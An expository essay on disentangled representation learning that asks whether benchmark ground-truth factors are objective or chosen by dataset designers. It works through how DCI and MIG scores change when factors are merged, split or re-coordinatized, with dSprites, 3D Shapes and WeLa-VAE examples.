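# Are the ground-truth factors in disentanglement research objective or chosen by the observer?

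## Factors of variation and who writes the list

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to describe complicated data, usually images, with a short vector of numbers, each standing for one property of the thing shown. For a picture of a ball on a table, one number might track the ball's horizontal position, another its size and a third its colour. Researchers call such properties factors of variation. To check whether a model has found them, they compare its numbers with a list of "ground-truth" factors supplied by whoever made the dataset. That person could record the ball's position as two coordinates or as a distance and an angle, and its colour as amounts of red, green and blue or as a hue. Each description fits the same pictures. Researchers disagree about whether the chosen list records something real about the pictures or only a decision by their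 maker.

### A shape on a canvas

Take a white heart on a black canvas of 64 by 64 pixels. The picture, a grid of 4,096 pixel values, is the observation. A small drawing program made it. The program took in a handful of settings (which shape, how large, turned how far, how far across, how far down) and returned the pixels. That program is the generator, each setting is a factor of variation, and a complete list of settings that together specify every picture is a factorization. As a function:

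image = g(shape, scale, orientation, x, y)

A second programmer could write a generator g′ that takes a distance and direction from the centre of the canvas instead of x and y, converts them back to x and y, and then runs g. Both programs draw the same pictures from different sets of factors.

The usual formal setting has the same parts. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-step process in which the factors **z** are drawn from a distribution P(**z**) and the observation **x** is then drawn from P(**x**|**z**). For the heart, the second step involves no chance. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) has a more geometric version, in which the possible settings form an open subset of a product S₁ × … × S_K, with one space per factor, and the generator maps them to observations. "Open"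 means that each factor can vary on its own from any setting. The first line of the set-up specifies the number K and the split into separate spaces, before any theorem.

A learner works in the other direction, using an encoder to turn a picture into a vector of numbers, called latents, that serves as its representation. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the standard model in this research, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent, the model uses them to draw a random value, and a decoder redraws the picture from these noisy values. Training lowers the sum of two penalties, one for errors in the redrawn picture and one for latent distributions that differ from a standard bell curve. Neither penalty is calculated from the factors. Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, stress that VAEs have no explicit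 mechanism for disentangling.

After training the encoder, researchers compute a score, such as DCI or the Mutual Information Gap (MIG), that compares its latents (usually the means, without the noise) with the listed factors.

### What the field set out to recover

Researchers hoped to recover underlying factors before the benchmarks existed. In their widely read survey *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) wrote that an artificial intelligence must learn to disentangle the "underlying explanatory factors hidden in the observed milieu of low-level sensory data". They reasoned that we seldom know in advance which features a later task will need, and features dropped from a representation can't be recovered, so the most robust approach is to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical.

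They also thought that factors tend to change independently of one another, that only a few change at a time between consecutive real-world inputs, and that what one learns about one factor mostly carries over to many settings of the others. Their examples were light sources, object shapes and surface materials, and they expected learners to find such factors mainly from vast quantities of unlabelled data. In this view, the factors already exist in the world, "a priori unknown", and the learner has to find them without anyone writing a list.

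Even so, Bengio and colleagues remark, in a passage on slowly changing features, that some factors, such as the x, y and z position of an object, should be a group of numbers rather than a single one. They do not say whether position then counts as one factor or three, and benchmark designers later had to decide.

Later work reduced the aim to an informal definition, which Locatello and colleagues give as the key intuition: a change in a single factor should lead to a change in a single latent. This definition can't be applied without a list of factors. When the heart slides to the right, one latent should change and the others should stay the same, but the slide changes a single factor only if the list includes x. If the list has distance and direction instead, the same slide generally changes two factors.

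Attempts to define disentanglement more precisely have not produced agreement. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, reported little agreement on what the generative factors are, or on whether each should get one latent or several. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) still found no universal consensus on what "disentanglement" and "factorization" mean. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict formulation often applies only to toy datasets that come with a predefined list of factors.

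*Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* (2022) lists properties of a factor that people mostly agree on. A factor encodes a single, semantically meaningful dimension of the data. Moving along it gives other valid data points, and a series of small moves must be consistent with the total move. A factor need not apply to all the data, since tail length is a factor only for mammals with tails. These conditions are sensible, but most of them do little to narrow the choice of factors. Moving the heart away from the centre gives valid pictures, and small outward steps add up just as small rightward steps do. Only the requirement that a factor be "semantically meaningful" could be a reason to choose x over distance from the centre, and it doesn't specify to whom the factor must be meaningful.

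### How three benchmarks fix the list

In practice, a dataset's designer chooses the factors. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) built *dSprites*, which they call a unit test for disentanglement. Each image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black canvas. They name six factors, but colour has only the value white, so five vary. The dataset contains every combination exactly once, giving 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. They say they chose the numbers of values to get the smallest steps that still made every image differ in its pixels.

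Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, did the same for a solid object in a room. They refer to floor colour, wall colour and object colour in the introduction, but to floor hue, wall hue and object hue in the table of values beneath it. Kabra, Burgess and colleagues (2019) released Multi-dSprites, which puts several sprites in one picture, as part of the collection *Multi-Object Datasets*. Dang-Nhu (2021), in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, scored models on Multi-dSprites using eight factors per object, three of them for colour.

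| Dataset | Listed factors (number of values) | Treatment of colour |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), x (32), y (32) | always white |
| 3D Shapes | floor hue (10), wall hue (10), object hue (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | one hue per surface |
| Multi-dSprites, as Dang-Nhu scored it | R (5), G (5), B (5), shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), x (32), y (32) | three channels per object |

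The choice of factors is easiest to see in colour. A latent that follows the wall's hue matches one listed factor in 3D Shapes, but a latent that follows a sprite's hue in Multi-dSprites matches a mixture of three. The 3D Shapes files store red, green and blue (RGB) pixel values, so the hue factors do not simply come from the file format. Kabra and colleagues drew the sprites' colours at random in HSV (hue, saturation, value) for one version of Multi-dSprites and in RGB for another, and they describe the dataset's colour label as RGB values. For at least one version, then, they sampled colours in one system and labelled them in another.

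A designer can also leave colour off the list of factors while keeping it in the images. Locatello and colleagues made a variant called Color-dSprites, in which each shape gets a random colour that they treat as noise. A VAE trained on it must still encode colour to reconstruct the images well, but a latent that tracks colour perfectly matches no factor on the list.

Position is the other obvious case. *Disentangling Action Sequences* (2020) says there are infinitely many ways to choose the two position factors of a moving rectangle, and that Cartesian and polar coordinates are the most common. Scale is less of a problem, because a designer who recorded a sprite's area instead of its width would change the numbers on one axis without mixing that axis with any other. Replacing x and y with distance and direction does mix them, and changes of this kind cause most of the difficulty.

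The collection from Kabra and colleagues also includes CLEVR, a dataset of rendered solids. Its factor list records each object's location twice, as a position in the scene and as pixel coordinates. It stores colour as an integer code for a category, whereas Dang-Nhu used R, G and B channels as the colour factors when scoring models on a version of CLEVR with up to six objects. The list also includes rotation because the rendering program had a setting for it, although turning a sphere, or turning a cylinder about its axis, makes no visible difference. Unsurprisingly, predictors of rotation from the latents had errors slightly larger than the rotation values (106 to 107 per cent).

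Kabra and colleagues say their factors include everything "necessary and sufficient" to describe and render the objects. The factors are sufficient, because the renderer can produce the picture from them. Calling them necessary is harder to defend, because a list that gives color as hue, saturation and value renders the same sprite.

Michlo and colleagues say that the choice of factors is up to the researcher and complain that the literature largely ignores this. A researcher may write colour as RGB, as HSV or as categories, may encode positions as binary or continuous values, and may split or merge factors. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019), Duan, Matthey and colleagues assume that one dataset has several plausible generators. For example, the same images could come from shape × colour × position or equally from shape × hue × saturation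 × position X × position Y. They object that the standard scores accept only one "canonical" factorization, which nobody chose in a principled way, and penalize a model for finding another that is equally valid. Three of these researchers, Matthey, Higgins and Alexander Lerchner, also made dSprites, so they have written such a list themselves.

Data that isn't synthetic has no drawing program to show which factors produced it. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, point out that in most practical cases a human annotator labels the factors as he or she perceives them, and these may not be the factors the environment used. Recent methods still start from a given list. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) assumes the target factors in advance, says that most earlier approaches do too, and leaves finding them automatically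 to future work.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The factors are subjective" can mean at least three things:

1. A disentanglement score has a value only relative to a listed factorization.
2. Observations alone do not determine the factorization.
3. No fact about the world determines it.

DCI and MIG scores are computed against a list of factors, so they depend on that list even when every entry is correct, just as an exam mark depends on its answer key. Duan and colleagues built a ranking that uses no list and instead measures how closely models trained from different random starts agree with one another. The factorization this ranking favors still depends on the inductive biases of the model class, though not on a designer's list.

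The claim about observations is that the pictures alone cannot determine the right list of factors. Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any generator with independent factors, another generator with thoroughly mixed factors produces the same distribution of observations. This counts against the objection that scores do depend on a list, but enough data would reveal the right one and the designer has only written it down early. If the claim about observations holds, the claim about scores does too, because a score that could identify the right list from pictures and latents alone would show that the pictures determine the list.

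Even in dSprites, the images alone don't determine the list of factors. The shapes' positions form a 32 by 32 grid, which is regular in x and y but irregular in distance and direction, so the data do reflect the designers' choice. But inferring the designers' list from this pattern requires assuming that true factors fill a grid, and that assumption doesn't come from the images.

The claim about the world is that the list of factors can't be settled even by pushing the object to see what changes, studying the physics of light, or asking which description lets an animal or a robot act well. This is much stronger than the claim about observations, and implies it, because pictures are only a small part of what there is to know. The claim has to exclude facts about how the generator was designed. The dSprites generator did have a setting for horizontal position, which is a fact about the world,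 but it only reflects the designer's decision, and the dispute is over whether anything could make that decision right or wrong.

Disentanglement scores change with the list of factors, but this does not settle whether the factors themselves are objective or chosen by the observer. Similarly, a city's latitude and longitude both depend on a coordinate system, and a different system would give different numbers. Yet the Earth's rotation determines the poles, and so the lines of latitude, while the zero of longitude runs through Greenwich by international agreement. Since both numbers depend equally on the system, one has to look at the planet to learn which part of the system is convention.

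In *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a thesis on motion perception, some latents of a VAE variant looked badly entangled because they carried information about every Cartesian component of an observer's velocity. When the velocity was relabelled in polar form, the same latents encoded only speed, and their score more than doubled. The thesis concludes that disentanglement "cannot be considered an inherent property of objective reality". Since only the list of factors changed, the result is strong evidence that the score depends on the list, but it does not show that the two lists were equally good. The thesis itself suggests a reason to favour the polar list, based on how animals move: they choose a direction and a speed rather than grid coordinates, so the polar list might be more relevant to their brains.

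Others hold the weaker claims and deny the strongest. Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement relative to a chosen decomposition and cite the impossibility theorem with approval, but then assume that the structure of the world determines a natural decomposition. Locatello and colleagues explain their own theorem by saying that any of infinitely many generative models could be the true causal one, and that the data cannot identify which. This wording allows that a true model exists. Even Michlo and colleagues, who call the ground-truth factors "ultimately subjective", end by calling for methods that can "uncover true meaning within the data". To establish the claim about the world, someone would have to show that each candidate for settling the list, such as symmetry, intervention, physical distance and usefulness for a task, either fails or itself depends on an observer's choice.

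## How a disentanglement score uses the list of factors

Anyone can check from the formulas alone that a disentanglement score depends on the list of factors. The score is a function of two inputs:

score = S(representation, factor list)

To compute a disentanglement score, a researcher runs the encoder on many images and puts each image's latents in a table beside its listed factor values. The researcher then measures how the columns of latents relate to the columns of factors, without using the images again.

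DCI and MIG both date from 2018, and researchers still use them. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports both, as does *GDLAM* (2026), a robotics paper whose latents describe a robot's hand movements. The two scores use the list differently, and a change that reduces one to zero can leave part of the other at its maximum.

### DCI

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed DCI because researchers were still judging disentanglement by looking at pictures. Say the encoder gives L latents and the list has K factors. The calculation has four steps:

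1. For each listed factor, train a predictor that takes all the latents and estimates the factor's value.
2. Fill in a matrix R with one row per latent and one column per factor. The entry R_ij is the importance of latent i for predicting factor j. In a linear predictor, this is the size of the latent's weight. In a random forest (a collection of decision trees), it depends on how often the trees split on that latent.
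3. Divide each row by its total to get shares P_ij. Separately, divide each column by its total to get shares Q_ij.
4. Compute the entropy of each row and each column of shares. Entropy is zero when one entry has everything and highest when all entries are equal.

The rows give a disentanglement score for each latent, and the columns give a completeness score for each factor:

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

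C_j = 1 + Σ_i Q_ij log_L Q_ij

A latent's disentanglement score, D_i, is 1 if the latent matters for predicting only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K. A factor's completeness score, C_j, is 1 if its predictor relies on a single latent and 0 if it relies equally on all L. Overall completeness is the average of C_j over factors. Overall disentanglement is the average of D_i over latents, weighted by each latent's share of the total importance, so latents that predict nothing don't affect the score. The third score, informativeness, is the prediction error. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) subtracts this error from 1 so that higher is better.

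Here is a small importance matrix, with columns already scaled to sum to 1:

| | scale | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| latent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| latent 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| latent 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Latents 1 and 2 each matter for only one factor, so both have D = 1. Latent 3's row totals 1.25, split into shares of 0.2 and 0.8, which gives D = 0.54. Weighting the three latents by 1/3, 1/4 and 5/12 gives an overall disentanglement of 0.81. Completeness is 1 for scale, 0.49 for x and 1 for y, for an average of 0.83.

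The score depends on the length of the list because the number of factors, K, is the base of the logarithm. A latent that matters equally for two factors has D = 1 − log_K 2, which is 0 when the list has two factors, 0.37 when it has three, 0.57 when it has five and 0.70 when it has ten. Adding factors unrelated to this latent therefore raises its score.

The score also depends on the kind of predictor. On Eastwood and Williams's images of a teapot, the same VAE had a disentanglement score of 0.67 with linear predictors and 0.86 with random forests. Eastwood and colleagues found that the predictor can also change which representation scores higher. On MPI3D-Real, about a million photographs of a robot arm, random forests gave the raw pixels 0.84 and a β-VAE, a variant of the VAE meant to disentangle better, 0.39. Neural networks gave the pixels 0.22 and the β-VAE 0.46. Two DCI scores are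 comparable only if they use the same kind of predictor and the same list of factors.

### MIG

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, wanted a score that needed no trained predictor, and built it from mutual information. The mutual information I(z; v) between a latent z and a factor v is the number of bits of uncertainty about v that z removes. It can't exceed the factor's entropy H(v), which is log₂ n when the factor has n equally common values. For K factors:

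MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_best; v_k) − I(z_second; v_k)] / H(v_k)

Here z_best and z_second are the latents with the most and second-most information about factor k. The six scales in dSprites, for example, have an entropy of log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. If the best latent has 2 bits of information about scale and the next best has 0.5, the entry for scale is (2 − 0.5)/2.58 = 0.58.

Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best latent so that the score falls when latents mix factors or when a second latent repeats what the first carries. But they calculate the score separately for each factor, without comparing what a single latent carries about different factors. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of such scores, that one latent can therefore carry several factors without lowering MIG.

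### What a perfect score certifies

When the listed factors are independent, a representation made up of the factors' own values is sure to score well. Eastwood and colleagues used the labels of MPI3D-Real as a representation, and it scored 1 on disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

They also proved a converse. Suppose there are as many latents as factors, all three scores are 1, the predictor is smooth and invertible, and the importance measure is zero only for latents that the predictor ignores. Then each latent is an invertible function of exactly one listed factor. This rules out every kind of mixing, but it shows only that the encoder has reproduced the list, up to the order of the factors and the labelling of their values.

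In a second test, they mixed the labels linearly so that every latent contained a nearly equal part of every factor. A linear predictor can still recover all the labels exactly, so informativeness is 1, but disentanglement and completeness are in theory 0. If the dataset's designer had listed those mixtures as the factors, the mixed vector would have scored 1, and the original labels would have had a disentanglement close to 0.

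### Changes to the list that leave the scores alone

Reordering the factors changes neither score, since both are sums over the list. MIG also stays the same if a designer relabels one factor's values invertibly. For example, if the list records a sprite's area instead of its width, there are still six equally common values, and the latents remove just as much uncertainty about them.

For continuous values, this holds only approximately. Researchers have to sort the values into bins before estimating mutual information, and stretching a scale can move data points from one bin to another. *GDLAM* avoids this problem for any relabelling that keeps the values in order, because it uses 20 bins per variable with the same number of points in each. Stretching can still change the result when bins have equal width. Carbonneau and colleagues tested latents that were stretched but strictly increasing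 copies of the factors. MIG fell as the stretching increased, although each latent still encoded a single factor with no loss of information.

A designer can also remove a factor from the list without lowering a perfect score. Carbonneau and colleagues copied eight factors into eight latents, then listed fewer and fewer of the factors. Both DCI and MIG stayed at their maximum. Researchers do leave factors out in practice. When Chen and colleagues introduced MIG, they scored models on dSprites using scale, rotation and the two positions, and treated shape as noise. A latent that combined shape with scale could get a perfect score with that list.

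Mixing is different. Replacing two factors with combinations of them, as a rotation or a switch to polar coordinates does, generally changes both scores.

### Merging and splitting factors

Bengio and colleagues left open whether an object's position is one factor or several. Suppose one latent exactly encodes a sprite's x position and another its y position, with 32 equally common values each. If the list treats x and y as separate factors, each has an entropy of log₂ 32 = 5 bits. One latent carries all 5 bits about x and the other carries none, so the score for x is (5 − 0)/5 = 1. The score for y is also 1, so MIG, the average of the two, is 1.

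If the list instead has a single factor, position, that factor has 32 × 32 = 1,024 values and an entropy of 10 bits. Each latent carries 5 of those bits, so the best and second-best latents tie. The factor's entry is (5 − 5)/10 = 0, and MIG is therefore 0, even though the latents are unchanged and together still determine the position completely.

The effect on DCI is milder. Both latents matter equally for predicting position, so completeness is 1 − log_L 2. This is 0 if the representation has only these two latents, 0.57 if it has five and 0.70 if it has ten, even though the extra latents say nothing about position. Disentanglement does not fall at all, because neither latent matters for any other factor. (If position is the only factor on the list, disentanglement has no value, since a logarithm can't have base 1.)

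These figures assume that the predictor treats the 1,024 positions as categories. A designer could instead number them as 32x + y, where x and y run from 0 to 31, and fit a linear predictor to the number. The weight on x is then 32 times the weight on y, and completeness with two latents is about 0.80 instead of 0. So DCI, unlike MIG, can depend on how the designer numbers the values of a factor.

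Splitting a factor has the opposite effect. A model could have one latent with 18 levels, one for each combination of the three shapes and six scales in dSprites, and two more latents that copy x and y. If the list of factors is x, y and "kind", which has the same 18 values, MIG and DCI disentanglement are both perfect. If the designer splits kind into shape and scale, MIG stays at 1, because the 18-level latent still carries all the information about both factors and no other latent carries any. DCI disentanglement falls, because that latent is now equally important for predicting two factors.

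The next table shows this for full dSprites lists, assuming that the latents copy the factors exactly and that equally useful latents get equal importance.

| Latents | Listed factors | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape, scale, orientation, x, y | shape, scale, orientation, x, y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| shape, scale, orientation, x, y | shape, scale, orientation, position | 0.75 | 1 | 0.89 |
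| kind, orientation, x, y | kind, orientation, x, y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| kind, orientation, x, y | shape, scale, orientation, x, y | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |

Carbonneau and colleagues measured something close to the merging case. They stored the cosine and sine of four angles in eight latents. MIG was 0.0, while DCI with random forests gave a completeness of 0.7 and a disentanglement of 1.0. They still prefer this representation for many applications, because an angle stored as a single number jumps from 2π back to 0, while its cosine and sine have no jump.

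Eastwood and Williams tested trained models on images of a teapot and listed its azimuth, the horizontal angle of view, as one factor. InfoGAN, a generative model that they compared with VAEs, encoded azimuth in three latents, two of which resembled a sine and a cosine. Completeness, which is higher when a factor is captured by fewer latents, was 0.59 for azimuth and between 0.91 and 0.96 for the other four factors when measured with random forests. Eastwood and Williams had expected azimuth to cause trouble, because a normally distributed latent can't accurately represent a circle. If they had listed the sine and cosine as two factors, those two latents would have counted in the model's favour.

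### Lists that repeat themselves

Physics doesn't always determine how many factors a list should include. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) describe a circuit in which a current flows through a resistor. Temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V all affect the sensor readings. Resistance depends only on temperature, and V = IR, so only two of the four can vary freely. They call a list of just T and I "equally valid", and say that the right level of detail depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation.

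The scores depend on which of the two lists is used. Suppose the latents copy all four quantities exactly. Temperature and resistance determine each other, so the latents for T and R carry the same information about both factors. This tie makes the MIG entries for both factors 0. The representation matches the list exactly and scores badly only because the list contains a redundant factor.

Joshi and colleagues found a smaller effect for DCI. When one listed factor was a function of another, the disentanglement score fell even for latents that copied every factor, because the predictors split importance between the two related latents. The drop shrank but did not disappear as they increased the number of factors from 5 to 20. Benchmark lists can also be redundant. For example, CLEVR's list includes two versions of each object's location.

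### Orientations that look the same

A list can also contain distinctions that the images lack. A plain square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, so if a list has 40 orientations spaced 9 degrees apart, only 10 of them look different for a square. An encoder can therefore recover at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 of the listed log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits, which limits the MIG entry for orientation to 0.62. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn, so it has 20 distinguishable orientations and a limit of 0.81. A heart has 40 distinguishable orientations and a limit of 1. For a dataset with equal numbers of the three shapes, the limit is the average of these three limits, which is also 0.81.

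Chen and colleagues noticed redundant orientation values in dSprites. They plotted their best models' rotation latents against the listed orientation, and the curves had two peaks for ellipses and four for squares. They took this as a sign that the models had found a more compact code, and wrote that factors with redundant values "may be one downside" of MIG. They added that such factors appear only in simple datasets such as dSprites, but CLEVR is a counterexample because it lists a rotation for spheres.

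A limit of 0.81 on one of Chen and colleagues' four factors lowers the overall score, which averages the factors, by at most 0.05. Their best dSprites model had a MIG of 0.53, so most of its shortfall from 1 must have other causes, such as noise in the latents.

The duplicates in dSprites may also not be exact. According to the description of the *dsprites dataset*, orientation takes 40 values in [0, 2π] and all the images differ. If the values are evenly spaced and include both 0 and 2π, each step is 360/39 = 9.2 degrees and a quarter turn is 9.75 steps, so no two orientations of a square match exactly except the first and last, which match for every shape. Some pairs look only a quarter of a step, or 2.3 degrees, apart. With this spacing, 0.62 is no longer a strict limit for squares, but to get far beyond it, a VAE with noisy latents would have to resolve 2.3 degrees in an image 64 pixels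 wide.

Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, treat the duplicates as exact and draw the stronger conclusion that the distinguishable combinations of shape and orientation don't form a simple grid, although the dSprites list presents them as one. This is because orientation repeats after a quarter turn for squares, half a turn for ellipses and a full turn for hearts.

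Gupta and colleagues trained a β-VAE on all of dSprites and measured how well a linear model could predict the factors from the β-VAE's latents when only two factors varied. The score was at least 0.99 for the two positions and for scale with shape, but 0.51 for scale with orientation and 0.63 for orientation with shape. This fits the symmetry explanation, but they did not test the cause, and the subsets were small (240 images for scale and orientation).

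Orientation may cause this trouble simply because it is circular. Gupta and colleagues made another dataset, FactoShapes, where an object's hue runs around a circle without repeating. A β-VAE still split hue between two latents, which carried 0.67 and 0.58 of its entropy, a gap of only 0.09. Their own method, FactoMap, put 0.89 of hue's entropy in one coordinate, but they had built a circular coordinate into it. So even without symmetric shapes, a β-VAE can get a low MIG entry for a circular factor.

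### The designers' reply

One can defend DCI and MIG by pointing out that neither was offered as a way to choose the list of factors. Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI for cases where "the ground-truth latent structure is available". Chen and colleagues wrote that such a score is possible when researchers know the true factors and also have reason to think them disentangled. On this view, there is nothing wrong with MIG falling from 1 to 0 when x and y become one factor. Anyone who lists position as a single factor is asking for a single latent that carries it, and the representation has no such latent.

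This is a fair defence of the formulas, but Chen and colleagues' second condition is the difficult one, and neither paper gives a test for it. Eastwood and Williams say that the factors of a synthetic dataset are "designed to be an ideal such representation", which leaves the decision to the designer. They hoped that their scores would remove the need for people to judge disentanglement subjectively by eye. The scores do remove that need when comparing models, but whoever wrote the list of factors has already made a similar judgement.

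Carbonneau and colleagues call the selection of factors "application-specific" and leave it out of their review. An application can sometimes determine the factors. *GDLAM* scores its latents against seven factors that it defines itself, six for the movement of the robot's hand and one for its gripper, which is reasonable if the robot's commands specify those same factors. No one has to control the heart in dSprites, so we can't use the same argument to justify treating its position as two factors instead of one.

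## Position and colour described in different coordinates

Even without a task, the pictures might give us a reason to describe the heart's position by x and y rather than by distance and direction. Bengio and colleagues expected true factors to change independently of one another, and many variants of the VAE reward latents that are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the others. If x and y were independent and distance and direction were not, that would be a reason to put x and y on the list of factors.

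### When each pair is independent

With the origin at the centre of the canvas, these formulas convert one system into the other:

r = √(x² + y²), φ = angle from the x axis to the point (x, y)

x = r cos φ, y = r sin φ

A heart at (3, 4) is 5 units from the centre at an angle of 53 degrees. If it slides one unit to the right, only x changes in Cartesian coordinates, but in polar coordinates the distance grows to 5.7 and the angle falls to 45 degrees. If it instead moves one unit straight outward, only the distance changes in polar coordinates, but in Cartesian coordinates x and y change to 3.6 and 4.8. Cartesian coordinates suit sliding, and polar coordinates suit turning and scaling about a centre.

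Independence depends on where the hearts tend to be. If p(x, y) is the density of positions, the density in polar coordinates is

p(r, φ) = r · p(x, y)

The extra factor of r appears because a ring of a given width has more area the farther it is from the centre. Two coordinates are independent when their joint density is a function of one times a function of the other.

Suppose the hearts fill a square evenly, with x and y each running from −1 to 1. Then x and y are independent, since every column of the square covers the same range of heights. But distance and direction from the centre are dependent, since a heart directly to the right of the centre can be at most 1 unit away, while a heart towards a corner can be up to 1.41 units away. If a heart is 1.4 units away, it must lie within 0.6 degrees of a diagonal.

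Now let the hearts fill a disc of radius 1 evenly. The density p(x, y) is 1/π everywhere in the disc, so p(r, φ) = r/π, which splits into 2r times 1/(2π). Distance and direction are independent. But if x is 0.9, y has to lie between −0.44 and 0.44, so x and y are dependent. (Their correlation is still zero, so a test that looks only for correlation would miss this.)

Under a round Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution that thins out equally in all directions, x and y are independent, and so are the radius r and the angle. The density in x and y is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2), which is exp(−x²/2) times exp(−y²/2). In polar coordinates, the density is r exp(−r²/2) times 1/(2π), the uniform density of the angle.

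| Distribution of positions | x and y | Distance and direction |
|---|---|---|
| even over a square | independent | dependent |
| even over a disc | dependent | independent |
| round Gaussian | independent | independent |

By the Herschel–Maxwell theorem, the Gaussian is the only distribution that looks the same in every direction and has independent x and y. A VAE compares its latents with this distribution. If a pair of latents matched it perfectly, their distance from the origin and their angle would also be independent.

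Independence favours one list of factors over the other, but which one depends on how the designers placed the hearts. The dSprites positions fill a square grid, so x and y are independent. If the designers had spread the same hearts evenly over a disc, distance from the centre and direction would be independent instead. Nobody sets the distribution in advance for photographs, so independence there could be real evidence about the factors, although the shape of the frame and the photographer's aim still affect where things appear in the picture.

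### What polar coordinates can't do

The two lists also differ in how smoothly their numbers change with position, and this difference depends on neither probability nor the observer's choice. Direction, like the teapot's azimuth, jumps back to 0 after a full turn, and it is undefined at the centre. It also changes abruptly close to the centre. Moving a heart 1 unit sideways changes its direction by 45 degrees if it starts 1 unit from the centre, but by 2.9 degrees if it starts 20 units away. On a canvas that includes its centre, x and y, unlike distance and direction, give every position exactly one pair of smoothly changing numbers.

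However, this is a reason to prefer x and y only when the data include the centre. The tip of a clock's minute hand stays at a fixed distance from the middle of the dial, so its direction alone gives its position. Describing the same position with x and y would take two linked numbers that always satisfy x² + y² = constant.

*From Core to Detail* (2026) gives two formal conditions that one could use to compare coordinate systems. Both use the metric, a matrix that records how far a point moves when each coordinate changes slightly. For polar coordinates the metric is

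| | r | φ |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 0 |
| φ | 0 | r² |

Changing r by a small amount dr moves the point by dr, and changing φ by dφ moves it by r dφ. The zeros off the diagonal of the metric mean that these two movements are at right angles. A representation is geometrically disentangled if all the off-diagonal entries of its metric are zero. It is statistically disentangled if the density of generated points is a product with one term per latent. When the latents are independent, this requires the determinant of the metric to be a product of the same form. Here the determinant is r², so polar coordinates meet both conditions.

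Cartesian coordinates also meet both conditions, since their metric is the identity matrix, which has determinant 1. Parabolic coordinates, which locate a point by two families of parabolas that cross at right angles, meet only the geometric condition, because their determinant, (σ² + τ²)², is not a function of σ times a function of τ. The conditions therefore rule out some lists of factors, but neither of the two that people use for position.

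### Getting both lists from the same pictures

In *WeLa-VAE*, Margonis, Davvetas and Klampanos (2020) tried to make models learn either x and y or angle and distance from the same images. They drew soft white blobs on a black canvas of 64 by 64 pixels, with 25 different blobs at every position, for a total of 102,400 images. They generated the positions from x and y, but regarded angle and distance as an "equally valid" pair of factors. They measured angle and distance from the top left corner, so the angle runs only from 0 to 90 degrees and never wraps round.

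Margonis and colleagues first trained β-TCVAE from 50 random starting points. This variant of the VAE, which Chen and colleagues introduced together with MIG, adds a penalty on total correlation, a measure of how far the latents are from being independent. In the good runs, one latent followed x and another followed y. In other runs the latents mixed the two coordinates, and no run produced a good polar representation.

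To get a representation based on angle and distance, the researchers added labels to the training data. They divided the canvas into wedges by angle and bands by distance from the corner, then labelled each image with the blob's wedge and band. Their model, WeLa-VAE (for "weak labels"), takes in the image and its labels and has to reconstruct both from two latents. Each label had between two and eight possible regions. With two regions, the labels give only whether the angle is small or large and whether the blob is near the corner or far from it. The layers, training settings and weight on total correlation were unchanged.

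Margonis and colleagues argued that the usual scores were unsuitable for measuring success, because the ground-truth factors were x and y and a perfect polar representation would have scored badly. They could have computed MIG against angle and distance instead, but a perfect polar representation would still have scored less than 1. Angle and distance are dependent on a square canvas, so even a latent that copied distance perfectly would carry some information about angle.

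Instead, they stretched one latent to run from 0 to 90 degrees and another to run from 0 to 90.5 pixels (the canvas's diagonal), treated them as an angle and a distance, and converted them to x and y. The error is the average squared distance between this position and the true one. They tried every assignment of latents and kept the lowest error. This measure also favours certain latents, those that vary linearly with angle or distance. A latent that followed distance exactly but on an uneven scale would produce errors, although its MIG would barely change.

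| Model | Lowest error in 50 runs | Mean of the best five runs | Mean of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE, no labels | 239.76 | 286.14 | 435.68 |
| WeLa-VAE, 2 regions per label | 83.47 | 94.30 | 255.28 |
| WeLa-VAE, 3 regions per label | 40.28 | 295.24 | 824.88 |
| WeLa-VAE, 8 regions per label | 160.74 | 275.18 | 659.80 |

The best WeLa-VAE run had an error of 40.28, or about 6 pixels, and plots of its latents showed a clear polar pattern. The best β-TCVAE run, which used no labels, had an error of 239.76, or about 15 pixels. But most WeLa-VAE runs failed. With three regions per label, the five best runs averaged 295. Without the top run, the other four averaged about 359, worse than the best β-TCVAE run. All 50 runs averaged 825, worse than the error of about 683 from always guessing the middle of the canvas. Two regions per label worked more reliably, with the five best runs averaging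 94 and the other 45 about 273.

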